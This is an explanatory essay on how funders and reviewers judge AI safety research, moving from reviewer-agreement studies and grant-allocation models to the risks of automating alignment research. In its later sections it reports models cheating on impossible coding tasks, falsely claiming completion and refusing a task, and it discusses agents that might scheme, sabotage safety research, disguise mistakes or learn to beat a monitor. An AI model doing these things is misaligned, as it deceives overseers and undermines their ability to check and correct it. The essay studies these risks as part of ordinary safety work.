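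All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing strong applications with one another. They would probably have agreed more if some had been hopeless. But funders also have to choose among strong applications once they have rejected the hopeless ones.

The reviewers met in four panels. An earlier analysis of those meetings, *"Your comments are meaner than your score"* (2017), found that discussion increased agreement within each panel but also increased disagreement between panels. People who discuss a decision may become more confident in a verdict that another group would not have reached. To find out whether discussion improves judgment, researchers have to compare people who took part with people who didn't.

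### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) made this comparison for AI safety in *TASTE*. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for four-month fellowship projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each.

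Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant something a full-time alignment researcher might suggest. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then in two pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the people in the other pair. Random choices would match about half the time.

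| Judgments | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only the judgments researchers felt strongly confident about after talking were clearly better than chance, at 68%. Averaging the two partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57%, so the conversation itself seems to have helped in these cases. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons and could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

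Baig and colleagues also wanted to test AI models, so they needed pairs of proposals with a fairly clear winner. They kept pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both proposals after discussion. They also capped each proposal at ten appearances, because four proposals appeared far more often than the rest. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

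Other researchers agreed with about 77% of these choices. This is an estimate because most pairs combined answers to different questions, so often nobody else had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who made the choice. The forum version of *TASTE* reports a more direct figure of 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

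The 77% agreement rate comes from cases chosen because they looked clear, so a funder shouldn't expect reviewers to agree this often on all the applications it receives. The rate also depends on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the choices, and agreement drops to about 70% without the four most common proposals.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, only just better than chance on 92 pairs. The others scored between 41% and 59%, so none clearly did better than guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time when the proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. In those cases it often chose the proposal that answered the question better, although it was instructed to judge the ideas on their merits. Its score on these 18 pairs rose to 47% when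 the question was hidden.

Readers of the forum post objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their judgments and the models had not. One of the people behind the study agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another about as often as the models agreed with the final choices.

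### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
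| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliar literature. A funder can reduce these disagreements by giving reviewers more time and choosing people who know the topic. One forum reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Serious grant reviewers usually take longer, although Pier's results suggest extra time doesn't guarantee agreement.

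The two largest causes of disagreement are differing views on whether a technique will carry over to new cases and on how much novelty is worth. More reading won't resolve either. Someone can test the first with an experiment, but no experiment can determine how much novelty is worth, so the funder has to decide.

All the proposals were for empirical work. One project, for example, would test whether a model gets better at attacking a monitoring system after seeing records of how the system behaved. Two people could find out in a few months. The ten researchers didn't judge a proof, a definition of agency or a programme that might take ten years, so their agreement rate is only indirect evidence about foundational work.

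Reviewers of theory might agree more about whether a result is correct, since they can check a proof, than about whether it matters. For example, no experiment could settle the dispute over how much MIRI's most impressive paper in 2016 mattered.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A study closer to theory gives some reason for optimism. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They suspected that people can judge an argument more reliably than the conclusion it supports, so they rated each critique on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much it weakened the position.

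People can agree on how strong some critiques of a moral argument are without sharing a theory of ethics. For example, one position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone. The argument for it is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise is only about what someone believes. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. The same raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1 out of 1.

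Cooper and colleagues measured agreement by having four people rate the same 52 critiques, with two others rating some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only if a point about the argument persuaded them, not just because others disagreed. Afterwards, only three large disagreements remained. The raters even converged on the strength of one critique, though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it.

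Most of the large disagreements had been about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needs. One that remained was about whether an imagined case was intuitively convincing, which is a common dispute in philosophy.

This is encouraging, but the raters who converged had talked to each other. Unlike Baig and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues did not compare researchers with people outside the discussion. The panels that reviewed medical grants also converged internally while moving away from one another. Someone would need to give the 52 critiques to a separate group to find out whether that group would settle on the same ratings.

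Funders could still borrow the method by writing out the argument that links an agenda to a risk and asking reviewers how strong each objection is, instead of asking whether the agenda is promising. Two people who disagree about agent foundations might agree that a particular objection is serious and unanswered.

### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each of two reviewers independently has a probability $a$ of choosing it. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

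$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, the same rate as the confident researchers in TASTE. But they would also agree 68% of the time if each were right only 20% of the time, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether they are usually right or usually wrong.

The rate is even less informative if their mistakes are not independent. The ten researchers came through two organisations, a fellowship programme called MATS and a research centre called Constellation. If people there share a mistaken view of which problems matter, they could agree on almost everything and be right no more often than if they had guessed at random.

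By the same formula, reviews can be useful even when agreement is low. Reviewers who are each right 62% of the time agree only about 53% of the time, but a majority of nine such reviewers would be right about 77% of the time. So a funder whose reviewers disagree could do better by adding reviewers, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare judgments with results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight research problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. A person or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them all on one chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. A final test score showed how good the solution was. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

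At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. (It refused to work on one of the eight problems, so this figure covers the other seven.)

Someone with an idea that every other expert dislikes can still win in *TasteVal* by getting a better score, but would count as wrong in *TASTE*. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two results, although the studies also tested different skills and mostly different models. Opus 5.5 came out too late for Baig and colleagues to test it.

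Funders of foundational work can't easily use *TasteVal*'s method. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, reliable scores. They didn't test whether people or models could tell which problems are worth solving, and that judgment is most of a funder's job. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell to 49% and 40% of what it had been. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it would be expected if the models' efficiency depended largely on good feedback.

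The problems also didn't require new foundations. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label 540 of the AI systems' solutions and found no basic component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. Both the AI systems and the experts succeeded by tuning, combining or modifying known methods, whereas agent foundations researchers are looking for concepts that nobody has yet.

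### The trouble with averaging scores

Funders often average reviewers' scores and pay for the highest-scoring proposals. This favours work that nobody dislikes. Four scores of 3 have the same average as two 5s and two 1s, but the split scores suggest that either two reviewers saw something the others missed or the idea appeals to only one school of thought.

Novel ideas may do especially badly. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Across 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, organisers cannot have caused either result by sending certain proposals to stricter reviewers.

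Novel proposals might have scored lower partly because they carried a real risk of failure. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared scores and not the results of the research. But a funder of foundational work is paying for new ideas, so it should worry about a process that marks them down.

The finding about expertise is harder to apply. Experts may notice more flaws in work they know well, so a funder that replaces general reviewers with specialists could see scores fall even if the quality of the work hasn't changed. But familiarity doesn't always make reviewers harsher, as Christiano's relative optimism about MIRI's work showed.

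Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal, much as Open Philanthropy did with its larger grant to MIRI in 2017. This protects unusual ideas but also lets through more bad ones.

### Dividing money between agendas

A funder can pay for several agendas at once and use the reviewers' opinions to set how much each one gets, without having to decide which reviewer is right.

Suppose a funder has four units of money, perhaps £4 million, to divide between two agendas. It thinks one agenda is worth three times as much as the other. Each agenda returns

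$$p\,(1-e^{-x})$$

on $x$ units, where $p$ is its value with unlimited money. The first unit buys 63% of that value, the next buys 23% and the third less than 9%. This is a simple way to model a field in which the best people and questions get money first. The numbers are invented.

If the returns add up, the funder should divide the money so that a little more would do equally well in either place. With $x$ units for the stronger agenda and $y$ for the weaker, this means

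$$3e^{-x}=e^{-y},\qquad x+y=4$$

Taking logarithms gives $x-y=\ln 3\approx1.10$, so the stronger agenda gets about 2.55 units and the weaker one about 1.45. The weaker agenda gets more than a third of the money even though the funder thinks it is only a third as valuable.

Hedging also protects the funder against getting the ranking wrong:

| Units for the favourite and the other agenda | Total return if the funder is right | Total return if the values are reversed |
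|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
| 2.55 and 1.45 | 3.53 | 3.22 |
| 2 and 2 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

If the funder's ranking is right, an even split returns only about 2% less than the best possible allocation, while giving everything to the favourite returns 17% less. If the ranking is wrong, the shortfall from backing only the favourite is far larger than 17%.

Reviewers who disagree strongly about value may therefore disagree much less about grants. If the stronger agenda is worth $r$ times as much as the weaker one, the weaker one should get $(4-\ln r)/2$ units. A reviewer who thinks the ratio is 10 to 1 would give it 0.85 units, and one who thinks the ratio is 3 to 1 would give it 1.45. It should get nothing only if the ratio is above about 55 to 1.

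The case for splitting is weaker for small funders. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a funder with less than 1.1 units should give its whole budget to the stronger agenda. This assumes that no one else is funding either agenda. If other funders have already given the stronger agenda two units and the weaker one nothing, the next pound does more good in the weaker one.

It also depends on the first money being the most useful, which may not be true of foundational work. A theorist might need several years of secure funding before producing anything. If neither agenda produced anything with less than three units of funding, the funder could properly support only one and should choose the stronger.

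### When agendas share an assumption

The calculation so far treats the two agendas as separate sources of value. But several alignment agendas may have the same goal, and they may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose either agenda could solve the problem, so a second solution would add nothing. Each depends on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true. If its assumption is true, the stronger agenda succeeds with probability $0.9(1-e^{-x})$ and the weaker one with probability $0.3(1-e^{-y})$. The ratio is still 3 to 1. The funder still has four units, but now wants to maximise the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

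| | Units for the weaker agenda | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to the stronger agenda | 0 | 44.2% |
| Best split, one shared assumption | 0.48 | 44.4% |
| Best split, two independent assumptions | 1.23 | 48.3% |

If the agendas share an assumption, adding the weaker one barely helps, because both fail if the assumption is false, and the stronger one will probably succeed anyway if it is true. If their assumptions are independent, the weaker agenda can succeed in cases where the stronger one had no chance, so it deserves more than twice as much money as it would if they shared one.

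(A shared assumption wouldn't change the split if the returns simply added up, because it would lower both expected returns by the same proportion. It would still make it more likely that the funder ends up with nothing.)

A funder should therefore count the different assumptions its projects depend on, as well as the projects themselves. Ten teams that test current models in different ways might all depend on later models resembling today's. Several theoretical programmes might all depend on developers choosing to build the kind of system the theory describes. A proposal that looks mediocre on its own can be worth funding if it would succeed under conditions in which the others would fail.

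Reviewers who score one proposal at a time can't see whether several proposals depend on the same assumption. To find out, the funder would have to ask them what each proposal assumes and compare the answers across all the proposals. The reviewers are likely to disagree about how probable each assumption is, but they may find it easier to agree on which proposals depend on it.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

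The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to choose among many agendas when it set up the Alignment Project, an international funding programme that began in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

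AISI judged every application on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. It shortlisted 101 applications and helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 received grants.

About 95% of the rejections happened in the first stage. The experts who read full proposals turned down only 41, so their disagreements could affect only a small part of the outcome. If the quicker first assessment was as noisy as the researchers' early judgments in *TASTE*, some of the best ideas may not have reached the experts.

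The feasibility and team ability criteria help reviewers spot plans that a team can't carry out, and the relevance criterion helps them spot good mathematics with no clear connection to alignment. The innovation criterion gives novel proposals explicit credit, which could offset the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found, unless reviewers mark the same proposals down for feasibility. The actionability criterion could count against foundational work, since a theorist may not know for years how to use a result.

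None of the five criteria asks what a project has in common with the others. AISI does say it wants a range of disciplines, and its three examples seem to depend on quite different assumptions:

- **LawZero**, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its training keeps the checker from acting like an agent as far as possible. This helps only if such a system can be useful without becoming an agent.
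- **Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris** and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. They also study what systems should remember or forget. Their work requires AI systems to respond to incentives in ways that economists can model.
- **Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli** are studying a training method that follows a known probability distribution, so that people can better predict what kind of model it will produce. They still have to show that such predictions help people steer training towards aligned models.

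A change in how developers build AI could ruin one of these projects without harming the others. But a project's academic discipline is only a rough guide to its assumptions. For example, an economist and a mathematician may both assume that an AI system has stable goals.

AISI could learn how well its selection works by following the 41 rejected finalists as well as the 60 winners. Some of the rejected finalists will probably find money elsewhere. If their research turns out about as well as the winners' research, the final stage of selection added little. The result would be easier to interpret if AISI had chosen among the borderline proposals by lottery, because the funded and rejected proposals in that group would then differ only by luck.

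### Paid reviewers and published summaries

Unlike grant reviewers, who judge work that hasn't happened yet, journal reviewers can check what researchers produced. A new journal, Alignment Journal, is trying to make reviewers' opinions more useful to outsiders. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. The papers under review include a proof that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world and an analysis of when optimising an imperfect proxy for human values ends in catastrophe.

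*An alignment journal*, which describes the founders' plans before the launch, argues that experts spend many hours reviewing a paper and that most journals then reduce that work to a decision to accept or reject it. The founders wanted one of the reviewers to write one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and on who should read it. A funder could learn from such a summary that reviewers found a theorem correct but doubted one of its assumptions.

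The founders suggested starting rates of \$100 plus \$20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another \$100 for each week saved and \$300 for writing the summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn \$600. The founders planned to adjust or drop the payments if they had bad effects, such as arguments over which reviews count as excellent.

Paying reviewers can get them to read more carefully, which might have prevented some of the misunderstandings in *TASTE*, but it is less likely to change what they believe about future AI. A paid reviewer can find a gap in a proof but may still fail to see where the work is heading, as happened in 2016 with the papers that led to logical induction.

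The choice of reviewers may matter more than their pay. Researchers can volunteer to review a particular paper, which should attract people who know the subject. But those most eager to review a paper on agent foundations may already believe in that approach. The planned rules partly address this, since editors would normally invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the paper's authors.

When the founders announced the journal in *An alignment journal*, one reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would welcome very speculative philosophy. The reader thought such work would be "especially hard for reviewers to judge". The founders replied that scope was a big question for them and that a list of suitable papers would help to make the case.

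The summaries will also underrepresent reviewers' harshest verdicts. Under the original plan, rejected papers get no summary, and authors who can't accept the wording of theirs may withdraw the paper. The wording caused little conflict when the founders tried the idea at a conference in 2025, so withdrawals may be rare.

Even an incomplete record would be useful to funders. If reviewers write down their doubts and most of them sign the summaries, as the founders hope, others can check in ten years whose doubts were justified. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were anonymous, so outsiders can't use the 2016 review to work out whose judgment to trust next time.

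## When AI systems produce the research

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the research that funders and journals judged, and they wrote it slowly enough that other people could read it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI systems that can do this can probably prove many of the theorems alignment theorists want, but it is much less clear that they can tell which theorems are needed.

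### What a checked proof leaves open

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The first version was too long for anyone to read, but once the software accepts a proof, a reader only needs to confirm that its formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

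The Leiden Declaration, from mathematicians and other scholars, warned in June that AI systems could produce plausible but incorrect proofs that people would struggle to verify, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Proof-checking software removes most of that worry when someone writes the proof in a language like Lean.

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, so it was easy to confirm. Foundational work in AI safety rarely starts with an agreed statement. Researchers have no agreed formal version of "this system does not deceive its users", and an AI system can prove a theorem about a bad version as easily as about a good one. An AI system might also find preferences that meet every condition in MIRI's off-button problem, but people still wouldn't know whether a trained neural network has such preferences.

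The Alignment Research Center plans to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without waiting for one. AI systems could help a lot with the estimator, because its accuracy is partly a mathematical question. But someone still has to describe the inputs the model will receive and decide which failures count as catastrophic. A mistake in either would make the estimate misleading even if every theorem behind it were correct.

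When AI systems can prove hard theorems quickly, reviewers also lose some of the evidence they used to rely on. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers were impressed by a MIRI paper that perhaps 20 people in the world had the background to attempt. Difficulty was never good evidence that a result mattered for safety, but it did show that a capable person had thought the problem worth months of effort. A funder who receives fifty hard theorems that an AI system proved over a weekend can't infer that a capable person thought any of the problems worth that effort.

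### Theorems without understanding

Mathematicians have lost a similar signal. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods. The medallists feared that mass-producing "true/false" verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

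Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. Interpreting an AI system's proof may "take a village", but he doesn't think that is necessarily a problem.

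This is a good reply for pure mathematics, because a theorem stays true while people work out what it means. It is less convincing for deconfusion, because a proof that nobody understands doesn't clear up anyone's confusion. But engineers can use a theorem without following its proof, as they do with encryption, if it guarantees a property they want in a system they plan to build. Automated proof should therefore help research programmes that aim for guarantees more than those that aim for insight, provided people choose the right definitions.

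Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may spend more time on definitions, research directions and "judging the depth and significance of ideas". Alignment experts often disagree about these things, and the best model in the *TASTE* study of research proposals matched experts' preferences only slightly more often than chance.

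### Tasks that people can't reliably judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next one is safe, and people delegate more of the work each time. Agents might sabotage this research, but the paper argues that people could end up deploying a dangerous system even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

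They distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because reviewers who share a bias will miss the same mistakes.

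Measuring safety is one of these tasks. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system directly, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how strongly a proxy result supports conclusions about the system itself.

Researchers also have to combine all their evidence into what Bowkis and colleagues call an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, where scheming means pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be both reassuring and well calibrated.

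A third task is to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing and whether they are broad enough together. Bowkis and colleagues compare people in the later stages of automation to a funding body that evaluates a grant's results. Open Philanthropy found this job hard in 2016, when it had only five results from MIRI to assess.

Science often recovers from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can count on this kind of correction, because people might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment.

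Developers found and repaired many faults in 2026 without a catastrophe, so this premise is too strong as a description of current systems. But the argument requires only that one uncorrected error be irreversible, and a record of errors that people recovered from can't show when that will start to happen.

### Why mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find

People make mistakes in research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to catch.

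**Training for approval.** Developers train AI systems partly on what people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. To see how this could backfire, suppose a system makes 90 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 82 mistakes in total and miss 18. If training simply eliminated the obvious mistakes, reviewers would miss only 9. But if it eliminated 60 and taught the system to disguise the other 30, there would be 40 subtle mistakes, and reviewers would miss 36 of them. They would also see only 4 mistakes instead of 82, and might conclude that the research had improved. (These numbers are invented.)

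**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent's writing style alone could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

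Copies of an agent have the same weights, training and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human researchers share assumptions too, but probably fewer.

AI systems can produce far more studies than people have time to read carefully. The more studies there are, the more ways they can depend on one another.

An argument that a superintelligence is safe might use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could examine. Reviewers would then be unable to follow the argument or check it for mistakes.

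These problems get worse once agents design the measures of success as well as the experiments. A flaw in one measure would affect every later study that tries to score better on it.

The evidence for the five reasons is uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work, but not that the mistakes are hard to find, since people caught these cases. Shared origins and volume are the safest predictions because they follow from how companies build and use AI systems. Unfamiliar mistakes could be an advantage when people and AI systems check each other, since each may notice what the other overlooks.

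### Ten studies that carry the weight of two

Shared mistakes matter most when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they may all assume the same theory of how models behave, for example that a model acts out one of the characters it learned in training, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

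A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose $n$ studies estimate the same quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two studies have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $m$ independent studies has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be just as informative:

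$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For ten studies with a correlation of 0.5, this is $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. Writing more studies barely helps:

| Number of studies | Equivalent independent studies, $r=0.1$ | Equivalent independent studies, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.998 |

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand studies are worth slightly less than two independent ones. AI systems make a thousand studies easy to produce, but they don't make those studies less correlated.

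The effect on a safety assessment can be large. Suppose people start with even odds that an agent is scheming, and each study on its own favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. If the ten studies are independent, the odds become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the odds are only $2^{1.8}\approx3.5$ to 1, and the chance is about 22%. A thousand such studies would lower it only to about 20%. (This calculation assumes that the errors follow bell curves.)

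In practice, nobody knows $r$, because people can't measure the effect of an assumption they haven't noticed. A single correlation can also miss a dependence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether the two match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in this way. The dependence can also change suddenly. If an agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could fail at once.

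People could avoid much of this by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose the papers, they would have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, although people can only map the dependencies they have thought of.

### Two ways to train better judgment

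If people can't rely on correcting mistakes later, agents have to do the tasks that are hard to judge well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to do this.

The first is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions. This might teach the agent what makes models honest. But if the existing tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent may learn to miss them too. Developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over, because that would require judging the agent's work on the harder task.

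Joe Carlsmith suggests a partial check on work that people can't grade in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the system can also do level 3 problems, provided the step from level 2 to level 3 is like the step from level 1 to level 2. A good theory of how trained skills carry over to harder problems could support that assumption. But such a theory is itself foundational work, so people would have to judge whether it was right.

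The second way is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check, which is one approach to scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one point that the conclusion depends on.

Judging research in parts has two weaknesses. First, some of the parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different model. Second, most proposals assume that a person can judge each part correctly, but even someone who was right about each part 95% of the time would get all of 20 independent parts right only about 36% of the time.

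The other weakness is in putting the parts back together. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its premises. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, so the same problem arises as with the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well.

Researchers can at least test both approaches on questions with known answers. They could have people use AI to help them judge work outside their field, then compare those judgments with an expert's. They could also plant errors in papers and see which ones reviewers find. Foundational work in AI safety offers few such questions, because experts still disagree about which of its results were valuable.

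### The hope that AI systems will find the answer

Some researchers see no real alternative to automating safety research. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says AI companies fear that people who try to do safety research without AI will be "left in the dust".

Carlsmith's argument for automation starts from the claim that building a system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the research system, and it would speed up the rest of the work. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the research system, which could then help with what they couldn't do alone.

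He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments or mathematical proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He counts attempts to define agency as conceptual, along with the work on logical induction, even though its theorems are proved. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research.

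Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he expects that developing the first good AI researchers will take mostly experiments and no major conceptual advances. Those systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed the mistakes could find them with AI help. They could also leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them.

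There is already some evidence for the first step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that reduced known faults in models, one at a time. The faults included deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether each fix worked, so the agents never had to decide what to measure.

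Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts that decision as conceptual work. He thinks such work will be harder to automate than running experiments because it has no verifiable sign of progress. This is a problem for Carlsmith's plan, since the experiments meant to make conceptual work easier to judge also need good measures. If the measures are poor, thousands of automated researchers could improve the scores while leaving the systems less aligned than if developers had followed their best guess.

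A reader of the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* worried that AI capabilities research may always be easier to automate than safety research, however hard people try. The reader's reason was that companies can ultimately judge capabilities work by objective results such as revenue, but have to judge alignment work by fallible human opinion. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes differ, because a company can repeat a failed training run but might not recover from a flawed safety case. He is somewhat reassured that companies also need better ways to evaluate AI work in fields like biology, but he concedes that they may develop these too late to help with alignment.

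Carlsmith proposes experiments very similar to those of Bowkis and colleagues, and both think people have to learn to evaluate AI research before they hand it over. They differ mainly in that Carlsmith expects the experiments to achieve more. His view would gain support if people with AI help could reliably find planted mistakes in arguments that are normally too hard for them to check. Bowkis and colleagues could still reply that real mistakes may not resemble planted ones.

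Christiano also hopes AI systems will do the research, but he is more worried. According to Patel, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI itself. People would then have very little time to read and judge the alignment research that mattered most.

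Despite this hope, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until their security and alignment methods are ready. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that he sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.
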